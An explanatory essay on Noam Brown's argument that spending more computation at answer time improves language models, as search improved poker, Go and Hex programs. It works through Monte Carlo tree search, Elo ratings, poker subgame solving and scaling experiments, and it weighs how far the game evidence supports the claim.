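# The argument from game-playing search to test-time compute in language models

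## How computers spend computation on a decision

Test-time compute is the computation an AI system uses after training to answer one question or choose one move in a game. Game programs have long used a lot of it, and a chess engine may examine millions of positions before it moves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used very little for years. Noam Brown's slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, put the cost of a ChatGPT query without extended reasoning at under a penny. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most prominent advocate of the view that language models can gain from extra computation much as game programs did. This section explains how each kind of system reaches a decision, starting with game programs because their methods are older and their parts are easier to tell apart.

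### The parts of a game program

The classic chess program combines a search function that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that scores the resulting positions. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also identifies it in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later programs kept both functions but learned much of what programmers had once written by hand. The best known are AlphaGo, with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

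A program of this newer kind has a policy, a value function and a search that uses both. The policy takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, without looking ahead. The value function takes a position and outputs a single number that estimates how likely the player is to win. In AlphaGo Zero, one neural network computes both, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

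The search also needs a simulator, which computes the state that follows from an action. In a board game, the rules are an exact simulator. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), AlphaZero uses the rules during search to work out the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game has ended and who won. Outside board games, a program usually has to guess all three.

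A simulator alone cannot try every possible game of Go because there are too many. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, gave the arithmetic in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A Go board has 361 points and a game can run to about 300 moves, so a naive tree of all possible games has on the order of 361 to the power 300 branches, far more than there are atoms in the universe. The policy makes the tree narrower by concentrating the search on a few plausible moves. The value function makes it shallower by estimating the result from a position, so the search doesn't have to play the game out.

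### One decision by Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is the method by which AlphaGo and its successors combine these parts. The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move it stores how often it has tried the move, the average value it found there, and the policy's probability. It then repeats a short routine, a "simulation", hundreds or thousands of times:

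1. Select. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT (below), does the same in the position that results, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. Evaluate. It runs the neural network once on the new position, which yields a probability for each of those branches and a value for the position.
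4. Back up. It retraces its path to the root, adds one to the visit count of each move on the way, and works the new value into each move's average. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value changes sides at every turn.

The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo still did some of this, but AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions with its network alone.

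The PUCT rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to Christopher Rosin in 2011 with later refinements by DeepMind, gives each move *a* the score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) the policy's probability, n(a) the number of times the program has tried the move, N the number of visits to the position as a whole, and c a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks with each visit. In MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, c grows slowly with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over a search of 800 simulations. The simpler version with a fixed c, which *AlphaViT* (2024) uses, serves well enough for an example.

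In this invented example, a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Values run from 0 (a certain loss for this player) to 1 (a certain win), an untried move starts with an average value of 0, and c is 1. N counts the initial visit to the position, so it is 1 at the first simulation, 2 at the second, and so on.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found | Move's new average |
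|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14 | A | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.17 | B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.20 | B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.22 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.24 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.26 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.28 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.30 | A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
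| 10 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.32 | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Without search the program would play A. The position right after A looks even, at 0.50. But the second simulation goes one move deeper, to a strong reply by the opponent, and there the value falls to 0.20. That drags A's average down far enough for B to overtake it, and B holds up under repeated visits. At the ninth simulation the program returns to A, whose neglect has by now raised its score, and finds the same bad news. The final tally is seven visits to B, three to A and none to C. AlphaZero in match play chooses the move with the most visits, so here it would play B. (Visit counts are a safer guide than averages, since a move that the program has tried once can owe a high average to a single mistaken estimate.)

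The search can still miss a brilliant move if the policy gives it almost no probability, because a search of ordinary length may never try it. Here, the search has not yet tried move C, and if the averages stayed where they are, it would not do so until roughly the fiftieth simulation.

The example also depends on the value function correctly evaluating the position after the opponent's reply. If the network had wrongly valued that position at 0.80, and given the same value on each later visit to A, the ten simulations would have ended with seven visits to A and three to B. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are sufficiently accurate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that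 errors tend to cancel when a search averages over many positions, whereas the traditional chess method, which backs up the single best line for each side, carries the largest errors to the root. In their tests, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and the leading conventional engine, Stockfish, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won the match without losing a game, though critics objected to the settings under which Stockfish played.

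Poker needs a different kind of search because a player cannot see the opponent's cards and so does not know which position the game is in. The program considers every combination of cards each player might hold. As play proceeds, it recomputes an equilibrium for the rest of the hand, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own.

### Elo ratings

Researchers measure the strength of game programs in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 64 to 36 in their chess match, which amounts to a lead of only about 100 points, as the blog post *Truth from Zero*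 (2017) points out.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a 100-point gap means the same odds between beginners as between champions, and the scale has no fixed top. Tests of language models mostly report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot pass 100. A curve that flattens on such a test may therefore reflect the test's upper limit as much as the model's ability. Silver and Hubert's team note, however, that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the differences in their Elo ratings.

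### Training compute and test-time compute

Developers spend training compute before anyone uses the system, and it sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The system uses test-time compute every time it runs. AlphaZero's training for chess took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating practice games and 64 more adjusting the network. In the match against Stockfish, the trained program ran on four chips and had one minute per move. If one ignores the differences between generations of chip, training used about as much compute as 680,000 such moves. Doubling the time per move would double the test-time compute without changing the network.

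Some search also happens during training. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move of its practice games, and its developers then trained the network to predict which moves the search had favored and who had won. The policy therefore learns some of what the search finds, and the next round of search starts from a better policy.

### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The software around it picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. In game-playing terms, the model is a policy, and each token is a move made without looking ahead.

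A language model runs its network once for each token it produces. Each run takes gradually more computation as the text gets longer, because the network has more text to process, but the amount does not depend on how hard the question is. A one-word answer to a sum takes about as much computation as a one-word answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics. A Go program can spend ten times as long on a difficult position if its operator raises the number of simulations. A language model that answers directly has no such setting and can use more computation only by producing more tokens, which it can do in five main ways.

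One way a language model can spend more computation on a question is to write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text before its final answer. Asked for 47 times 36, a model can write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, then give 1,692. Each partial result becomes part of the text the network uses to compute the next token. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. If a direct answer takes 200 tokens and the reasoning before it takes 20,000, the computation rises about a hundredfold.

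A second way is to sample many answers to the same question and take a majority vote. The answers differ because the software picks tokens at random. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

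A verifier, meaning anything that judges whether a finished answer is right, can help in that case. It could be a proof checker, a set of tests for a piece of code, or another neural network. If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 independent samples from the same model have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9^20), which a perfect verifier would find. The chance of success is usually lower in practice because neural network verifiers make mistakes and the samples are not really independent. Shurui Liu's *Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's talk, gives this lack of independence as a reason why sampling stops helping, since repeated attempts can duplicate the same error.

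Tree search over partial answers comes closest to what AlphaZero does. The positions are half-written answers, the moves are possible next steps, and a value function estimates how likely each half-written answer is to succeed, so the program can drop poor beginnings early. The next position is easy to compute because it is the old text plus a sentence. But the rules of Go also supply a list of legal moves and an indisputable result at the end, and an argument in prose has neither. If a step acts outside the text, such as sending a message to a customer, the program must also predict the result or take the step and observe it.

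The last option is to run several cooperating agents, which can be copies of one model or different models. They work on parts of a task, each with its own chain of thought, and exchange results. The benefit is mostly speed. A chain of thought is serial, because each token depends on those before it, and Brown warns in his slides that the waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck. By his account, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes, while the software that now organises models into longer projects runs for days or weeks. Parallel methods shorten the wait, but in the same slides Brown rates sampling and voting as less efficient for the computation they use. Separate attempts each start from scratch, so they can't build on earlier reasoning and its mistakes the way a long chain of thought can.

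## The argument and three ways to read it

Brown has made his case for test-time compute since early 2023, in interviews, posts and lectures. Pieced together from those statements, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. In poker, Go and other games, programs that computed for longer before acting played far better. Their developers would have needed thousands of times more training compute to get the same gain from training alone.
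2. The benefit comes from weighing more options before committing to one, which is useful outside games too.
3. On many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Brown usually leaves this premise unstated when he argues from games.
4. Language models already have sensible first ideas about almost any subject, but they spend a small and nearly fixed amount of computation on each answer.
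5. Training can't keep growing tenfold at a time for much longer, because the bills become too large. Spending on a single answer has far more room to grow.
6. Conclusion: if someone finds a general way for language models to spend more computation on each answer, the models will gain a great deal.

Brown draws premise 1 largely from his own work. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025, he said that thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger in poker, Hanabi (a cooperative card game) and Diplomacy (a board game of negotiation). For Go, he points to AlphaGo, which took about 30 seconds per move. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from just after o1's release in September 2024, he said AlphaGo was noticeably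 worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly.

Premise 2 extends the argument from games to everything else, and the record of game programs only partly supports it. Monte Carlo tree search worked well in Go but, as Brown told Sequoia, doesn't work in poker, so poker needed its own search method. One can equally conclude that looking ahead helps whatever the algorithm, or that nobody had yet found a way of looking ahead that worked across domains. Brown ends the slides of his 2026 Stanford lecture with a passage from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, who holds that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. That is a good generalisation from the history of AI, but it leaves open what search over an essay or a business plan would look like.

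### Checking and producing

In the Sequoia interview, Brown called premise 3 the generator-verifier gap. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid, so a person with unlimited time would eventually get it right. By contrast, two years of thought won't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan, because recognising the right name is as hard as coming up with it. Brown also uses this gap to define reasoning problems as those where considering more options for longer helps. He doesn't claim that the definition is canonical, and it makes part of his case, that longer thought helps on reasoning problems, true by definition. He still needs evidence of how many of the problems people care about are reasoning problems in this sense.

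Go doesn't fit the Sudoku pattern neatly, because nobody can confirm at a glance that a move is the best one. A Go program can check its moves using the rules and its value function, but a language model writing a chain of thought has to rely on its own ability to notice mistakes. Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1, told Sequoia that he had not expected a program that only predicts the next token to do this. He became convinced when he read outputs in which the model labeled a step wrong and went back to try another. Going back helps only if the model is better at spotting a mistake than at avoiding it, which is premise 3 applied to a single step.

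Many researchers have objected to Brown that mathematics and programming have clear tests of success and most other work does not. In the Latent Space interview, he answers with the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. No test can show that a report is the best possible, but people use the product a lot and, in his view, can tell a good report from a mediocre one. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, and a reader who can't check the facts may prefer the more confident report. Still, the example shows that premise 3 can hold in a looser form, in which judging a report is easier than writing one, even though the judgment is inexact.

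A checker is also useless if the model never produces the right answer. In The Transcript Desk's 2026 interview *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Francois Chaubard pressed Brown on the case of a model that has seen only bubble sort, a slow way of sorting a list. Chaubard doubted that any amount of thinking would lead it to merge sort, a much faster method. Brown conceded that it probably wouldn't if bubble sort was all the model knew, and said that this is why developers train on diverse data. He argued that as long as the model has some chance of stumbling on merge sort, it is easy to notice that the list now gets sorted faster.

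More computation trivially helps on problems with a perfect checker. As Brown remarked to Sequoia, a computer could, in the limit, go through every possible proof in Lean, a language in which machines can check mathematics, and would eventually find a proof of the theorem in question. The interesting claims concern how quickly more computation helps. At one cent per attempt, finding the answer costs about a dollar if the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, but about ten million dollars if it succeeds once in a billion, even with a flawless checker.

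Premise 5 is about money. According to TubeGraph, a site that automatically summarizes videos, Brown told the investment firm Redpoint that training costs had risen from thousands of dollars for GPT-2 to perhaps hundreds of millions, and that further tenfold increases would become unaffordable. People might pay millions of dollars for the answer to a crucial problem, roughly eight orders of magnitude more than the penny that a ChatGPT query cost. That figure measures how much more people could spend, not how much better the answers would get.

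### Who expected what, and when

Over a meal in late 2021, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist at the time, asked Brown when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far away. Language models were general, but they lacked a general way to reason, and he thought finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that the field needed something beyond pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, but suggested that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown told Latent Space this story in 2025 and said he had been wrong. According to TubeGraph's summary, he had expected the work to take at least a decade, but the answer came in two or three years.

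The only record of the conversation is Brown's account from more than three years later, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to him. Sutskever also had grounds for optimism that Brown didn't know about. Researchers at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose and, Brown thinks, had some success.

Brown published his own prediction in February 2023, when he worked at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he observed that researchers were scaling up training while the computation used to answer each question stayed fixed. He said that the methods from poker and Go were "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way to use extra computation could bring "huge, huge gains". In July 2023 he joined OpenAI and announced on Twitter that he would look for such a method. In the same series of posts, he estimated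 that matching the benefit of AlphaGo Zero's search would take about 100,000 times more pre-training, and suggested that success might one day bring language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4.

He told Latent Space that he had conclusive signs of success by October or November 2023. The team had been discussing how to make models backtrack and correct themselves, and tried letting them think for longer, "at least as a baseline". The behaviour they wanted appeared without anyone designing it. Some colleagues remained doubtful. Many at OpenAI valued the work more as a way to learn from limited data than for its use of test-time compute, and one researcher left for a competitor thinking that the team was overestimating its importance.

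Outsiders knew little of this. On 22 November Reuters reported that OpenAI had a new method called Q\*. Two days later Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, guessed that it was a tree search over lines of reasoning, guided by a network that scores each step. Such a method would have closely resembled AlphaGo's.

From then on, Brown had already seen results when he spoke publicly. He gave his lecture *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024) at the University of Washington in May 2024, before the release of o1. In the abstract, he credits search and planning with a key role in poker, Go and Diplomacy and promises to point to possible uses elsewhere in machine learning. An audience would have heard a forecast, but Brown had been convinced for about half a year that the approach worked.

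Brown gave his best-known version of the argument in *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a talk at a TED event on 22 October 2024, almost six weeks after OpenAI released o1. He said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker had improved his program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

The 2026 Stanford slides give the tidiest version of the story. They go from yearly competitions between ever larger poker programs to the gains from search in poker and Go, and then to a slide with the question "Is there a general way to scale inference compute in LLMs?" The next slides cover chain of thought, voting and o1. This history is a little too neat, since in 2021 the lecturer had expected a general method to take far longer to find.

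### Three readings

These statements can support three claims of very different strength:

- The weak reading is that some general method of spending test-time compute will bring language models large gains.
- The quantitative reading is that the gains will be as large as in games. In terms of the exchange rate, thinking longer would replace about as much training compute for a language model as it did for a poker or Go program.
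- The methodological reading is that the method will be search in the style of AlphaGo, with a tree of possible continuations and a value function to guide it.

| Statement | Reading it supports | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever to Brown, late 2021 | Weak | Before the result, but known only from Brown's account in 2025 |
| Brown to Imbue, February 2023 | Weak; counts against the methodological | Before |
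| Brown's posts on joining OpenAI, July 2023 | Weak, with a hint of the quantitative | Before |
| Lambert, November 2023 | Methodological | After OpenAI's internal result, before o1 |
| Brown's Washington lecture, May 2024 | Weak; compatible with the methodological | After the internal result, before o1 |
| Brown's TED talk, October 2024 | Quantitative, if one carries the poker figure over | After o1 |
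| Brown's Stanford lecture, 2026 | Weak | After o1 |

The weak reading can best be described as a prediction that came true. Brown stated it before he joined OpenAI, and o1's accuracy rose as the model thought longer. But the prediction was conditional, and it was vague because he gave no date and no measure of "huge". He also had earlier evidence to draw on. In 2022 researchers had already shown that language models do better when a prompt asks for a chain of thought, or when they vote over many samples. According to the Stanford slides, however, voting stopped helping before 100 samples. In early 2023 it was still unclear whether anyone could get further gains at much larger budgets.

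Brown never quite asserts the quantitative reading. The figure in his TED talk describes a poker program. His 2023 posts come closest, but "1,000 times better" than GPT-4 has no agreed unit, and he made the claim conditional on the research succeeding. The hosts of Latent Space are less careful. Their introduction to the 2025 interview treats it as well understood that, for reasoning models, one unit of test-time compute is equivalent to making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger. Brown's own range, which went up to 100,000, was for games, and he gave it to explain what language models had lacked.

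The claim is also hard to test directly. If a model cost $100 million to train, one with 100,000 times the training compute would cost $10 trillion at constant prices, so nobody can build it and compare. Researchers can only measure the exchange rate between training and test-time compute over smaller ranges or for smaller models, then extrapolate.

Brown's statements count against the methodological reading more often than they support it. He called the game methods domain-specific in 2023, before there was any result to explain. After o1 came out, he contrasted its general way of thinking with AlphaGo's tree search, and Ilge Akkaya, also on the team, described o1 as a model that learned to think through reinforcement learning. According to TubeGraph's summary, Brown advised Redpoint to start from a broad domain such as language and scale test-time compute there, rather than extend an algorithm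 that works for a particular game. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, so the evidence here is only what the team has said. Still, Lambert's guess looks like a poor description of o1, though it was sensible in November 2023. OpenAI's choice of method doesn't settle whether tree search could help language models.

### The limits Brown acknowledges

Brown told Latent Space that a model needs a certain ability before extra thinking helps it much. He gave the example of a pigeon, which would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. He believes reasoning methods would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and notes that chain of thought did little for very small models. He said he had not measured exactly where the benefit begins. If he is right, the exchange rate varies with a model's ability, and a figure measured on one model may be badly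 wrong for a weaker or stronger one.

A related weakness of the comparison with games concerns learning from scratch. AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. Brown told Chaubard that when researchers tried the same in StarCraft, a video game with far more possible actions, it didn't work well. He thinks a program might in theory do without human data given enough training, but that the knowledge language models absorb from human text has been extremely important.

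Questions of pure recall gain little from longer thinking. Without web access, someone asked when a person was born either knows the date or doesn't, and thinking longer can at most narrow the guess. With web search, a model can use the extra time to look for the answer and compare sources. Brown guesses that image recognition also gains less than other tasks, though he thinks longer thinking helps in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken.

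His most technical reservation concerns self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play converges to a strategy that on average will not lose to any opponent. That is clearly what one wants in Go, but even in poker it has a drawback, because a program that plays safe wins less from a weak opponent than a human expert would. Brown first looked for such a strategy in Diplomacy, where seven players have to cooperate as well as compete, and found that it didn't work well.

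Mathematics has no opponent. One could invent a contest in which one model sets problems and another solves them, but the setter could win by repeatedly asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard but would teach the solver nothing of interest. Brown told Latent Space that the AlphaGo analogy fails here, then softened this to say that the step will be harder than it was in Go. His reservation is about a way of training models, so it doesn't count against the weak reading. It does weaken the case for expecting language models to far exceed human ability by the same route as AlphaZero.

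A program searching a game tree can also undo any move it tries during the search. Brown pointed out to Latent Space that a robot can't undo an action that broke something. The robot can try the action in a simulation first, if it has one accurate enough to show the damage.

Money and time are also constraints. Brown told Sequoia that returns clearly diminish as a model thinks for longer, and he told Latent Space that the wait itself is a problem. If a model thinks for three weeks, researchers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before they can plan the next experiment. He called this the strongest case for expecting slow progress. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he said that performance on basically any reasoning benchmark still rises with thinking time, and proposed running many agents in parallel to avoid the wait. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,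 a famous open question in mathematics, by a system of 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Brown granted that the science of how agents scale to those numbers is not yet very good.

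## Experiments in poker, Go and Hex

Brown's argument starts from the claim that searching before acting improved a poker or Go program as much as roughly 100,000 times more training would have. The figure comes from a few published experiments. In poker and Go, researchers compared the same program playing with and without search. In Hex, a simpler board game, one researcher varied training and search separately to measure how much of one replaces the other.

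### Poker

In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, with $120,000 in prize money as an incentive to play well. According to Brown's Stanford slides, the group's program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, a heavy defeat. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

Poker programs of the time mostly played from a strategy their developers had computed in advance. The two-player no-limit game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve, so developers simplified it. They sorted similar hands into groups called buckets, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed a near-equilibrium for the smaller game. During play, the program looked up its bucket and followed the stored strategy, known as the blueprint. A blueprint with more buckets is a larger model and takes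 longer to compute.

The alternative is subgame solving, in which the program stops during the hand and solves the rest of it in finer detail than the blueprint. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game called Coin Toss to explain why this is harder than looking ahead in Go. Only Player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or play on and let Player 2 guess the side. Player 1 then loses a dollar if the guess is right and gains a dollar if it is wrong.

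Player 2 does best to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Player 1 then gains an average of 50 cents by playing on with heads and loses an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as by selling, and so breaks even overall. If the two sale prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing part of the game is unchanged. A program that looked only forward from the guess could not discover this, because the best strategy depends on the sale prices, which are in a branch the players didn't take. Brown, Sandholm and Amos conclude in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that positions in such games have no well-defined value, so a program can't look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches, as AlphaZero does.

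The simplest form of subgame solving, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Safe methods let the opponent, in the recalculation, decline to enter the subgame and take what they would have earned against the blueprint. This ensures that the new strategy is no easier to beat than the old one. Brown and Sandholm refined this by also counting what the opponent gave up on the way to the current position, and by using estimates of what each hand would earn under good play.

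Testing these methods required games small enough to measure a strategy's exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much worse than equilibrium a strategy does against an opponent who knows it completely and responds perfectly. Brown told Imbue that he cared about this worst case because people are very good at finding weaknesses, and he wanted a strategy that would hold up even if the other players knew it. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the same unit, Claudico's actual loss to the professionals was 91.

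Brown and Sandholm built two versions of hold'em that end after the flop, when three shared cards are on the table, and one that ends after the turn, when there are four. They computed blueprints with different numbers of buckets and measured their exploitability with and without subgame solving, which began once the flop or turn was dealt. The figures below for play with search come from the method that did best overall.

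| Game | Search during play | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets (flop) or 20,000 (turn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | No | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Small flop game | Yes | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | No | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Large flop game | Yes | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | No | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Turn game | Yes | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, 200 buckets with search nearly matched 30,000 buckets without it. Adding search was equivalent to using about 140 times as many buckets in the small game and about 110 times as many in the large one. Both figures are interpolated between points that Brown and Sandholm measured.

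In the turn game, no blueprint came close to matching search. Increasing the number of buckets a hundredfold, from 200 to 20,000, roughly halved exploitability, while search cut the 200-bucket figure by a factor of six. If every further hundredfold increase halved exploitability again, matching search would take about 2.6 halvings, or about 160,000 times as many buckets (100 to the power 2.6; 180,000 with unrounded figures). The same calculation from 2,000 buckets gives a multiplier of about 110,000. Brown's slides cite this paper for a scaling curve in a "medium-sized poker game", most likely the turn game, because only its numbers give a multiplier near 100,000.

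The famous figure comes from extending a curve measured over a hundredfold range by another factor of a thousand or more. Starting from 2,000 buckets, 110,000 times more would be 220 million, but the turn game has only about 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with one bucket for each situation, about 28,000 times the original 2,000, would lose nothing by grouping hands, and its exploitability would fall almost to zero. The real curve must therefore drop below the extrapolated line before that point, so the true multiplier for the 2,000-bucket blueprint is smaller than 28,000. Full-sized hold'em would allow much more scaling, but the experiment covers only the cut-down games.

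In his TED talk, Brown spoke of a model 100,000 times larger that had trained for 100,000 times longer. He was probably describing a single increase twice, since a program needs about 100,000 times longer to work through a table 100,000 times larger. If the two increases were separate, they would multiply to ten billion times more computation.

Search could also make a strategy easier to exploit. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8, though it did surprisingly well in most of the other tests. The gain from search therefore depended on a decade of theory about how to search when cards are hidden, as well as on the extra computation.

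Brown and Sandholm also looked at bets missing from the blueprint. The standard remedy was to round them, for example by treating a $101 bet as $100. In their test, rounding left a strategy exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a player who folded every hand would lose about 750. Nested subgame solving, which calculates a new response each time the opponent makes an unexpected bet, reduced exploitability to between 119 and 150.

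Libratus, the successor to Claudico, used nested solving from the third betting round onward. Brown spent a year on it, working almost nonstop, and told The Transcript Desk that the group couldn't afford to test it against professionals. It played earlier programs instead, but luck plays such a large part in poker that he had no good sense of its win rate before the match. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists, who split $200,000 according to how well they did. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, far more than luck could explain.

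Libratus's match result was almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's. Search may not account for all of that gain, because Libratus also had a new training algorithm that skipped unpromising actions. The tests on the cut-down games are better evidence of search's effect. Search did make strong play possible with cheap training. A later program of Brown's, which beat human players at six-player poker in 2019, cost under $150 to train.

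### Go

AlphaGo Zero offers a cleaner comparison, because the same trained network played with and without search. Silver and colleagues trained the final version for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, then held a tournament with five seconds per move. The full program, with search, rated 5,185 Elo. The bare network, which played whichever move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the bare network should win about one game in 200,000.

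The bare network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using search and 176 graphics processors. Two years of better training had made up for nearly all the benefit of AlphaGo Fan's search. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so the bare network would have been a clear underdog against it.

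Brown's estimate that pre-training would have to grow about 100,000-fold to match AlphaGo Zero's search depends on how many Elo points a given increase in training adds. A gap of 2,130 points over five tenfold increases implies 426 points per tenfold increase, or a little under 130 per doubling. Silver and colleagues compared particular networks and did not measure this rate. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as a rate taken from elsewhere, and a modest change in that rate changes the estimate greatly.

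Their comparison of network designs also shows that changing the design is an alternative to search, alongside increasing size and training time. They trained four networks on the same fixed set of games. Switching to a residual network, a newer type, improved the full program by over 600 Elo. Having one network compute both the policy and the value added around 600 more. Together, the two changes added over half as much Elo as search did, with no additional training data.

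### Hex

The best measurement of the slope comes from Hex, a much smaller game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. He wanted to know whether experiments on small boards predict the results of experiments on large boards, which take more compute.

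Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the training runs varied in length. He saved copies of each program as it trained, 2,800 in all, and computed their Elo ratings from hundreds of millions of games between them. The best programs also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set perfect play to zero Elo, so his scale has a known maximum, unlike those for chess and Go. The study took about 600 hours on single graphics cards.

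Jones took the strongest program trained with each amount of compute. Between random play and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. This rate was nearly the same on every board size, but each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger boards well. On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo apart, which at this rate corresponds to four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.

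All of these programs searched 64 positions before each move. At the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, a physicist known for his work on scaling laws for language models, Jones then varied the size of the search from one position to 512. He found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search at the same level of play, so training compute and test-time compute trade off at close to one to one. This replacement can continue until the program looks at only one position, which means it no longer searches.

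Jones offered a toy model for the slope and credited it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws *n* numbers and the other *m*, every one of the *n* + *m* numbers has the same chance of being the highest, so the first player wins with probability *n* / (*n* + *m*). A player with twice the compute wins two games in three. The model gives exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones measured 500 points, which means that a player with twice the compute wins about 70% of the games.

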